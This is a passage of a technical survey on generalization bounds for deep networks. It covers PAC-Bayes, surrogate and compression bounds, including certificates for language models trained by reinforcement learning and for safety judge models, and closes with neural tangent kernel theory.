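The CIFAR-10 bound uses the 15,000 images left over from training the prior. If the prior's central network were simply tested on those images and had the same 14.9% error there, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error of at most 16.0% for that single fixed network, at 95% confidence. The best PAC-Bayes bound in the CIFAR-10 experiments was looser, at 16.67%, and came from a different objective. This supports Picard-Weibel and colleagues' objection that such bounds are a complicated form of testing.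 The method does let the posterior learn from the same images used to certify it, which could matter when data are scarce, but here it gained very little from them.

Random priors avoid this objection but produce a less accurate network. The randomized convolutional network with a random prior had a test error of 5.13% on MNIST, compared with 0.92% for ordinary training. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term during training, the test error fell to 3.05%, but the bound rose to 28.24%.

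### Tightening the bound without extra data

Better optimization has brought only limited progress with random priors. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived a way to minimize the kl bound directly instead of a looser approximation. For a fully connected MNIST network like the one in the table, three objectives all gave bounds of 31.5% after tuning, practically the same as the earlier 31.55%. This suggests that the obstacle is the choice of distributions rather than the optimizer. On CIFAR-10, they obtained bounds of 74% to 76% for small networks of four or five layers, below the 90% error of guessing. For larger networks, the optimizer returned the prior and the bounds were vacuous.

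García-Pérez and colleagues blame a penalty that grows with the number of weights, and doubt that PAC-Bayes in its current form can explain why deep learning works. The theorem doesn't require the penalty to grow this way, but using independent Gaussians can cause it to. Suppose a network's output depends on 1,000 weights only through their sum. A posterior with correlated weights can fix the sum while letting the weights otherwise vary. With independent weights, the sum is precise only if every weight is, which makes the penalty 1,000 times as large if all the weights have the same prior.

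Rescaling can also inflate the KL. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden unit. If both of its weights have posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the KL is 1. After the rescaling, the incoming weight has mean and standard deviation 10, the outgoing weight has mean and standard deviation 0.1, and the KL is about 99, although the distribution over functions is the same.

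The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every posterior at once, so one may choose the rescaled version with the smallest KL without adding a correction for the choice. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the best rescaling is unique for the usual zero-centred Gaussian priors and give an algorithm that converges to it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it typically reduced the KL by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, making some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The method needs no additional data and assumes only that the activation function permits rescaling, as ReLU does. The bound still applies to a randomized network, and halving a bound that is several times the test error doesn't bring it close to the estimate from a held-out test set.

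### Guarantees for the original network

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) present a bound that applies to networks exactly as trained and falls outside the PAC-Bayes framework. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a penalty that depends on how many training images fall into each region. For a large vision transformer with a 20.3% test error on ImageNet, they report a bound of 30.0% when they use the validation images to choose the regions. With randomly placed regions, the bound is 35% or 40%, depending on whether they define the regions using another trained network's features.

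The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it allows the network to depend on the training data in any way. The penalty is 26.5 points for both this transformer and a ResNet-50, and it would be the same if the labels were random. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels, so the theorem would guarantee an error of at most about 31% on new random labels, where the true error is 99.9%. Without a further condition that excludes such networks, Than and Phan's numbers are not valid guarantees.

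A sounder way to certify the original network uses a second one as a surrogate. If the surrogate is right on an image and the original agrees with it, the original is right too. Hence

population risk of original ≤ population risk of surrogate + probability that the two disagree

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the surrogate's risk by whatever method suits it and estimate how often it disagrees with the original network on fresh images. These images don't need labels, because disagreement depends only on whether the two predictions match. The original network can have any architecture and training method.

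They tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%. All bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | Bound on original, MNIST | Bound on original, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes, prior trained on part of the data | 4.83% | 28.13% |
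| Trained on a small selected subset | 3.90% | 57.13% |

The tightest results depend on an ordinary held-out test of the surrogate. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 has a KL divergence of only 1.6, so its guarantee also comes almost entirely from data that its prior had not used. Bazinet and colleagues also computed Than and Phan's bound on these tasks and got 86.55% for MNIST and 90.58% for CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of random guessing.

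The method is useful when unlabeled images are plentiful and labels are expensive. The CIFAR-10 experiment used about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. Testing the ResNet-18 directly on those images, using their labels, would have guaranteed an error of at most about 7.6% at the same confidence, less than half the best surrogate bound.

The surrogate method also can't give the original network a lower bound than its surrogate, even when the original is more accurate. The compressed CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 14.95%, about 9 points more than the original, so the two must disagree on at least about 9% of images. This disagreement raises the original's bound, although the original is right in most of those cases. The bound was 20.15% for the compressed network and 35.06% for the more accurate ResNet-18.

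## Compression bounds for language models

A PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior is infinite for a network with fixed weights. A prior over bit strings avoids this problem, because every trained network can be stored as a finite string of bits. If the string is short enough, the network can have a useful guarantee without any randomness in its weights. Bounds of this kind now exist for language models with billions of parameters.

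### A penalty for every bit

A compression bound starts with a code, chosen before the data is seen, that turns strings of bits into networks. A network with a description of K bits gets weight 2^−K. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the weights of all the networks add up to at most 1.

The finite-class bound gives every function an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. Here a network's share is δ · 2^−K, so networks with short descriptions get larger shares. For a single fixed network, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the network's share and solving for ε gives

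population risk ≤ empirical risk + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This holds for every network in the code at once with probability at least 1 − δ, by the union bound. The bound is nearly the same as the PAC-Bayes inequality for a posterior concentrated on one network.

The decoder has to know where a file ends, so the file alone is not a prefix-free description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) puts the file's length in front, using a code that needs 11 bits to write the number 80. An 80-bit file therefore has a 91-bit description. At 95% confidence and with 10,000 examples, the penalty is the square root of (63.1 + 3.0)/20,000, or about 0.06, so the network's error rate on new data is at most 6 percentage points above its error rate on the sample.

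The Inception network from the opening example takes up 52,780,864 bits, and writing its length adds only 34. With 50,000 training images, the penalty is 19.1, the same as in the finite-class bound, because a code that stores every network in full gives them all the same description length. If that network could be compressed to 10 kilobytes, its penalty would fall to 0.74. No code can compress every network this much, because there are at most 2^K descriptions of K bits.

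The ideal K would be the length of the shortest program that outputs the network, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this in general, but the length of any actual description is an upper limit on it. Using that length instead keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that computing the bound only requires training a network with any optimizer, measuring its training error, and putting that error and the size of the stored file into the formula.

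### From ImageNet to language models

Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression in 2018 to get the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. With 1,281,167 training images, the penalty in the formula above drops below 1 only if the compressed network is smaller than about 460 kilobytes. The team took a MobileNet, a network small enough for phones, removed many of its weights and rounded the rest. The resulting bound on the error rate was 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is barely non-vacuous.

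*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) obtained shorter files by restricting training. Training adjusts only a short list of coordinates, which a large random matrix converts into the full set of weights. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild the matrix, so the file needs only the coordinates, rounded to a few levels. This method lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5% and gave a bound of 58.2% for CIFAR-10.

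Wilson cites a much better figure from the same work, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with 95% probability, to show that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. But that result uses a prior trained on part of the data, so one could object that it is mostly a complicated held-out test. Another result from 2022 is more relevant to language models. When training started from a network already trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1%, because the file had to describe only the changes to that network.

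Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but a language model's loss has no upper limit. The tokens in a text also depend on one another. In a 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues bounded the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, no token can have a loss above log₂ 500,000, or about 18.9 bits. They handled the dependence between tokens by treating whole documents as the independent examples.

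Combining random coordinates with LoRA shortened the file. LoRA is a training method that freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones. For the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the combination gave a bound of 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. The bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong was 96.4%.

A large corpus contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one for sequences of dependent variables. It compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text, so the tokens need not be independent.

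Counting tokens instead of documents makes the bound much smaller. A model with 70 billion parameters, rounded to two bits each, takes up 140 billion bits. If a trillion tokens of training text form a billion documents, the square root in the bound is roughly 7 when n counts documents and 0.22 when n counts tokens, before multiplying by the range of the loss. Lotfi and colleagues used token counts to obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B by rounding the weights of the finished model, without special training. However, this guarantee is narrower than one based on documents. It covers the average loss if the next token were drawn again after each context already in the training text, not the loss on new documents.

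Finzi and colleagues asked in 2025 how such bounds change with scale. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. At four bits per parameter, the square root is then √(4 ln 2 / 40), or 0.26, whatever the size of the model. Finzi and colleagues replaced the range of the loss with its variance, which shrinks as models improve. They also found that larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded. Both effects make the bound on the generalization gap smaller for larger models, whereas classical bounds get worse with every added parameter.

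### Models trained by reinforcement learning

All of these results concern models trained to predict text. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, for example by running unit tests on code, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of models trained this way from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

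The model's answers are random, and their distribution depends on the weights. Zhu and colleagues handle this by fixing the randomness in advance. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. One can sample exactly from these probabilities by dividing each score by the sampling temperature, adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution, and picking the token with the highest total. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, their scores differ by 0.85 at a temperature of 1, and the noise reverses their order 30% of the time.

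The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so one can imagine drawing all of it before training. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model, and the argument from the first part of this section applies. For n problems with r answers to each, and an update to the base model that takes up C bits,

expected accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

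The 1 in the first bracket covers the choice of problems, and 1/√r covers the randomness of the answers. With 64 answers per problem, the bracket is 1.125. The Gumbel device may not be necessary. Each model's average accuracy on a problem is already a fixed number, and if one waits until after training to sample the answers for the final measurement, Hoeffding's inequality covers their randomness without a union bound.

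Getting C small enough was harder. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student to imitate it, a process called distillation. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a training signal at every token instead of one reward per answer. The student could change each weight matrix W only by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₁₆P₁₆)Vᵀ

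This method is called TinyLoRA. U, Σ and V come from the frozen matrix W and describe the directions in which it stretches its inputs most. The matrices P come from a shared random seed. Only the 16 numbers in v need to be encoded for each weight matrix, which makes 3,984 numbers across the 249 weight matrices of a model with 4 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. In two of the four domains, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to a value close to zero, which made the compressed files for those domains less than half as long as the other two.

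The last column below gives the penalties from the formula at 95% confidence. Each includes 2.2 points because the measured accuracy comes from a random sample of 4,096 of the problems.

| Domain | Problems | Bits in the update | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

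This agrees with the main result of Zhu and colleagues, who report guaranteed accuracies within 6 to 11 points of the measured ones. The guarantees are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the improvement from training provably extends to new problems from the same source. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. The checker for database queries rejects any answer without the required tags, and the base model scored only about 4% on that task.

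The gap of 6 to 11 points is between the bounds and the student's accuracy. The teacher was more accurate than the student, by another 6 to 11 points in three of the domains. Distillation gave better bounds than training the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, which lowered them by 15% on average. An ordinary LoRA update to the same model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely Zhu and colleagues rounded it. With a smaller base model of 2 billion parameters and the thinnest possible LoRA update, the guaranteed accuracy was still below what that base model achieved before the update.

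A held-out test would again have given a tighter result. Testing on 4,096 fresh problems with 64 answers each gives a penalty of about 2.4 points, provided the model was chosen without looking at those problems. This guarantee could have applied to the teacher without any compression. Fresh problems were plentiful, since each training run took 200 steps with 64 problems per step and so used at most 12,800 problems, under 3% of even the smallest collection.

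Zhu and colleagues state two limits. The bounds hold only if the model's users pose problems from the same distribution as the training problems, and nobody has shown that much larger models can tolerate such severe compression. The theorem covers models that act over several turns, provided the environment responds deterministically or its randomness can be fixed in advance, as the sampling noise is. In the database experiments, the model could send up to five queries before answering. The theorem does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

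### Safety judges

Lamb and colleagues used still smaller updates for safety judges, or guardrail models, which read a prompt and another model's response and classify the pair as safe or unsafe. Developers often have to adapt such a judge to their own rules with only a few hundred labelled examples, and would rather not set any aside for testing.

Lamb and colleagues also started from TinyLoRA, using a variant where all the weight matrices in a layer share the same trainable numbers. With one number per layer, an update to Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge with 32 layers, consists of 32 numbers, which take up 64 bits at two bits each. The decoder also needs a scale to convert the two-bit codes back into weights, and a separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits. Their method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

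With 792 examples, the size of the smallest benchmark, the simple formula gives a penalty of 51 points for 576 bits and 20 points for 80. (The actual files are slightly longer because they also have to record such things as the random seed.)

Two-bit rounding turns every number into −s, 0 or +s, where s is the shared scale. If s is large enough to avoid cutting off the largest number, every number less than a third as large becomes 0. So Lamb and colleagues search for a smaller s that cuts off a few large numbers but preserves more of the small ones. Rounding to two bits raised the judges' error on the training examples by an average of 12.5 points with the original scale and 6.5 points with the new one.

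The experiments tested five judges, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The bounds come from the kl version of the PAC-Bayes inequality and were on average about 1.5 points tighter than those from the simple formula. The ranges below cover all five judges.

| Benchmark | Examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
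| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within about two points of the test error. With only 792 examples, they are loose but still below the 50% error of a coin flip. For ordinary LoRA, all the bounds are 100%, even on BeaverTails, where its updates take 0.8 to 28 million bits.

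Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the true label (0 or 1), and describe these bounds as non-vacuous. Whether that is true on Egida depends on the definition of "non-vacuous". The Egida bounds lie between 0.307 and 0.337, which is below the maximum score of 1 but above the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering "50%". On the two larger benchmarks, all the Brier bounds are below 0.25.

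The paper concludes that the tightness of the bound depends more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the judge. This follows largely from the method, because the formula includes the length of the update but not the size of the base model. For every judge and every benchmark, the ordinary LoRA update had a lower test error than LoRA-GT but no guarantee. Choosing an update by its bound can therefore reduce accuracy. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the version with the tightest bound had a test error of 20.4%, while the version that did best on held-out examples had 16.8%.

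The best amount of rounding depended on the number of examples. Two bits per number gave the tightest bounds on the two small benchmarks, and four bits did on the two large ones, where extra bits add little to the bound and rounding errors matter more.

Unlike most papers on such bounds, this one compares them directly with held-out tests. The compression bound is tighter when developers hold out very few examples, by up to 27 points on Egida. But the held-out test gave the tighter bound once about 10% of the examples were held out on the two smallest benchmarks (about 80 examples on Egida), or about 1% on Aegis. The case for compression bounds as certificates is therefore fairly narrow even where labelled data are scarce, though they let developers train the judge on every example.

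### What the base model contributes

In both 2026 papers, the guarantee applies to the compressed model and assumes i.i.d. data. For the judges, the monitored model, its system prompt and the mix of prompts must therefore stay the same. The base model adds nothing to the penalty because it is part of the decoder, the fixed procedure that turns a file into a model. If the file had to include the 4 billion parameters of Qwen3.5-4B at 16 bits each, the penalty for the mathematics problems would be about 24,800 percentage points.

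Leaving them out is legitimate as long as the base model does not depend on the particular examples used to compute the bound. It may depend on the distribution those examples come from, as Lamb and colleagues point out. The judge's base model can therefore already contain a lot of general information about unsafe text, which is why such small updates are enough.

Suppose the model had already memorized the correct answers to all 10,000 examples in the sample. An 80-bit update that makes it output these answers would have an empirical risk of 0, and the formula would give an error of at most 6%, even if the model did no better than chance on everything else. The proof fails at its first step because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen independently of the sample, and here every network that the code can describe contains information about the sample.

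A small overlap with the pretraining data weakens the guarantee only to a limited extent if its size is known. Suppose the measured error is 10% and at most 20% of the examples were in the pretraining data, regardless of their difficulty. In the worst case, all the errors are among the other 8,000 examples, which gives an error rate of 12.5%. Those examples are still a fair sample, but the penalty for an 80-bit update rises from 5.7 to 6.4 points because there are fewer of them. The guaranteed maximum error therefore rises from about 16% to 19%. This correction can't be made if the size of the overlap is unknown.

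Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so this is a practical concern. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the judges' training data. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the question. Their problems come from public collections, including MMLU (exam questions, 2021) and NuminaMath (mathematics problems, 2024), both of which are older than the base model, released in February 2026. The base model was much less accurate than the student, so it evidently couldn't recite the answers when asked. But fine-tuning might make memorized answers easier to retrieve, and this would count as generalization under the bounds. Using problems written after the base model was finished would remove the doubt.

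### The dispute over explanation

Wilson argues that bounds of this kind demystify generalization in deep learning, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a precise formal measure under which large networks are simple. Wilson proposes file size as that measure. Unlike VC dimension, it can distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels, and the theorem connecting it to generalization is decades old.

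His main example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of x to the power j. The polynomial is flexible enough to fit pure noise, but if the data lie on a straight line, the fit will be a straight line, because using higher powers would only add to the penalty. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward some solutions. He thinks neural networks are similarly biased toward functions with short descriptions, and that this bias gets stronger as the networks grow.

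Wilson doubts that the preference for simple solutions comes mainly from gradient descent. He cites experiments in which other researchers drew random weights until they found a set that fit the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained normally, possibly because simple solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than complicated ones. He acknowledges that researchers still don't know why larger models compress better, and that they poorly understand how networks learn useful representations.

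Sterkenburg and colleagues think that accounts like this leave a gap. They see no counterpart for individual models to the classical theorem about simple classes. They also think that calling a property such as having a short description "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption that models with this property are good for the task.

They also object that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. A code that makes one model short can be exchanged for another that makes it long. Counting parameters has the same weakness. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension. (Bits do better than parameters on this example, because α needs more and more digits to fit more arbitrary labels.)

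Compression bounds are theorems about individual models, so they look like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. The 2022 compression paper attributed this compressibility to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues regard as the kind of assumption that needs defending. One defence they consider is that the world itself is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it.

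The disagreement is partly about which fact needs explaining. If a network has low training error and compresses to a short file, the theorem fully accounts for its small generalization gap without assuming that the world is simple. The choice of code, if fixed in advance, affects only how tight the bound is. Classical theory has a similar limitation, because it can't guarantee that a simple class contains a function that fits the data. The contrast that Sterkenburg and colleagues draw therefore seems too sharp on this point.

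A small VC dimension guarantees a small generalization gap before training starts, whatever the data, whereas a description-length bound guarantees one only if training returns a network with a short description. The theorem gives no reason to expect that it will. Wilson's evidence that this does happen is empirical, and much of it comes from networks that researchers deliberately made compressible. The safety judges had lower test errors with ordinary LoRA updates than with compressed ones, and none of these bounds explains why the ordinary updates generalize.

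Fine-tuning also shows how the length of a description depends on the language used. An 80-bit file describes a safety judge only to someone who already has the 8 billion weights of Llama Guard, which were trained on an enormous amount of text. The judge is very simple in a language that includes those weights, but the bound then accounts only for the last small step of its learning. A bound on pretraining has to start without learned weights, and the best guarantees for pretraining are much further from the measured performance.

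## The neural tangent kernel and training at infinite width

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds start from a trained network. They don't predict which network gradient descent will find or whether it will fit the training data. In 2018 theorists began to answer these questions for idealized networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit, training a network is equivalent to training a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, and an explicit formula describes the network at every moment of training.

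### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Radford Neal showed in 1994 that, before any training, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer is a Gaussian process. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) reviews the argument and extends it to deep networks. Neal's argument assumes that all the weights are drawn independently at random and that the variance of the output weights is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units. For a given input, the output is then a sum of N independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The outputs for any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process.

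A covariance function completely describes a Gaussian process with zero mean. For example, suppose the outputs for two inputs each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Among random networks that output 2 for the first input, the average output for the second is 1.8.

For deep networks, Lee and colleagues repeat the argument layer by layer, letting the widths go to infinity one after another. If the signals entering a layer are Gaussian with a known covariance, the covariance after the layer is

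C_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[ φ(u) φ(v) ]

Here φ is the activation function, and u and v are Gaussian variables with the previous layer's covariance for x and x′. The constants σ_w² and σ_b² set the variances of the random weights and biases. For ReLU units, the expectation has a closed form.

Conditioning this Gaussian process on the training labels gives predictions by matrix algebra. This is Bayesian inference with random networks as the prior, but it doesn't describe how gradient descent changes a single network.

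### How the outputs change during training

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied gradient descent by following the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let f(x) be the output for input x, let θ₁, θ₂, … be the parameters, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the n training examples. If the steps are infinitely small, each parameter changes at the rate

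dθ_p/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) · ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θ_p

By the chain rule, the output for any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · dθ_p/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) · (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

where

K(x, x′) = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large if the same parameters affect the outputs for x and x′ in the same way, so that correcting an error on one input also moves the output for the other. If f now stands for the list of outputs on the training inputs, y for their labels, and K for the n × n matrix of kernel values, the equation becomes

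df/dt = −K(f − y)

So far this is true of any differentiable model. The difficulty is that K depends on the parameters and so changes during training. If K were constant, the solution would be

f(t) = y + e^(−Kt) (f(0) − y)

The error along each eigenvector of K decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero.

Take two training points with labels 1 and 0, and suppose that K has 1s on the diagonal, 0.5 elsewhere, and that both outputs start at 0. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The sum of the two errors therefore shrinks as e^(−1.5t) and their difference as e^(−0.5t), which gives

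- f₁(t) = 1 − ½ (e^(−1.5t) + e^(−0.5t))
- f₂(t) = ½ (e^(−0.5t) − e^(−1.5t))

| Time | Output for point 1 (label 1) | Output for point 2 (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The output for the second point starts out correct but rises to 0.19 because the point resembles the first one. Telling two similar points apart is the slow part of training. Jacot and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early, since the network learns the components with large eigenvalues first.

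The same equation gives the output for a new input. If that output also starts at 0, it ends at K(x, X) K⁻¹ y, where K(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. For an input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two training inputs, the final prediction is 0.67. Conditioning Lee and colleagues' Gaussian process on noise-free labels gives the same formula with a different kernel.

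### Why the kernel stays fixed

The following two-layer network shows why K hardly changes when the hidden layer is wide:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵣ aᵣ · max(⟨wᵣ, x⟩, 0)

Each of the N units has random Gaussian input weights wᵣ and an output weight aᵣ of +1 or −1. Training changes only the wᵣ. For inputs of length 1, K(x, x′) is the inner product of x and x′ times the fraction of units that are active on both. This fraction is an average over N random units, so at the start of training K differs from its limit by about 1/√N.

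Suppose there is one training example, its label is 1 above the initial output, and half of the units are active on it, so K is 0.5. The derivative of the output with respect to each unit's weights contains the factor 1/√N, so each active unit's weights move by only about 2/√N before the error is gone. For N = 10,000, this is 0.02. Each unit's contribution to the output is also multiplied by 1/√N, so the movement changes the output by 0.0002 per unit. But all 5,000 active units change the output in the same direction, so together they change it by 1.

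K changes only when a unit switches on or off. Here, the units that switch off are those whose input was between 0 and 0.02 and whose output weight is negative, about 0.4% of the total.

| Units | Movement of each active unit's weights | Change in output | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1 | −0.0004 |

During training, the weights change by order 1/√N, the output by order 1, and the kernel by order 1/√N. In the infinite-width limit, the network fits its data while the kernel stays fixed.

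Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activation functions and a factor of 1/√(width) in each layer. At the start of training, the random kernel converges to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. It stays at that limit for any fixed length of training. The limit is the sum of the covariance of the Gaussian process, which comes from training the last layer, and a term that comes from training the earlier layers. The earlier layers contribute even though each hidden unit's activation barely changes.

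The limiting kernel does not depend on the labels. An infinitely wide network of this type measures similarity between images in the same way whether it is trained to recognize cats or to fit random labels, so it does not learn features.

### What a fixed kernel makes provable

The loss of a neural network is usually not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent might get stuck far from the minimum. With a fixed kernel, the loss is convex in the network's outputs, and gradient descent drives the training loss to zero, even on random labels, if every eigenvalue of K is positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for inputs of equal length, networks with at least one hidden layer and any activation function that isn't a polynomial.

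The kernel can help with generalization too, because its relation to the labels enters the bounds. Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu proved a bound in 2019 that *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarizes, for a network with L layers, as being of order

L · √( yᵀK⁻¹y / n )

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smallest-norm function that fits the labels. With the kernel matrix from the two-point example, it is 1.33 if both labels are 1, and 4 if they are 1 and −1. Labels that agree on similar inputs give a smaller bound.

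This bound, unlike a VC bound, can pass the randomization test. Suppose the labels are random signs and K has 0.5 on its diagonal, as in the two-layer network above. The expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is then the sum of the reciprocals of K's eigenvalues, which is at least 2n. The square root in the bound is therefore about 1.4 or more, so the bound is vacuous. It can be far smaller for true labels if inputs that are similar under the kernel tend to have the same label.

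Statisticians could apply what they already knew about kernel regression to wide networks. In *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review a theorem that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network stays within any chosen distance of the kernel solution, for all inputs and at all times, so its population risk is also close to that of the kernel method. In the classical result for kernel regression with n training examples, if the kernel's jth eigenvalue falls like j^(−β) and the target function has smoothness s relative to the kernel, then stopping at the best time gives an excess squared error of order n^(−sβ/(sβ+1)). With β = 2 and s = 1, eight times as much data reduces the error to a quarter.

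These results are much more informative about learning than a parameter count, but they apply to a finite network only if it is wide enough.

### How wide the network has to be

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues gave one of the first answers, for the two-layer ReLU network above. They assume that all inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel, which guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, λ₀, is positive.

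Their proof combines two facts:

- As long as the smallest eigenvalue of the actual kernel matrix stays above λ₀/2, the loss falls exponentially, and no unit's weights move further than about n/(λ₀√N).
- As long as no unit's weights move further than a small multiple of λ₀/n², too few units switch on or off to push the smallest eigenvalue below λ₀/2.

If N is so large that n/(λ₀√N) is below the limit on movement, neither condition can fail before the other, so both hold throughout training. Solving for N, and allowing a failure probability of δ, gives a required width of order

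N ≥ n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³)

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ is 1.6 × 10^28. With 3,072 input weights per unit, a network of that width would have about 5 × 10^31 weights. The small Inception network that fitted random labels on the same images had 1.6 million.

The other factors increase the required width further. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are 0.5, so λ₀ is at most 0.5 and 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 16. At δ = 0.05, 1/δ³ is another 8,000, and the width rises to about 2 × 10^33. Similar images also reduce λ₀. If just two images, treated as vectors, are 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart, λ₀ is below 0.02 and 1/λ₀⁴ is nearly 9 million. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) points out that λ₀ changes with n, so the n⁶ factor alone doesn't give the full dependence on n.

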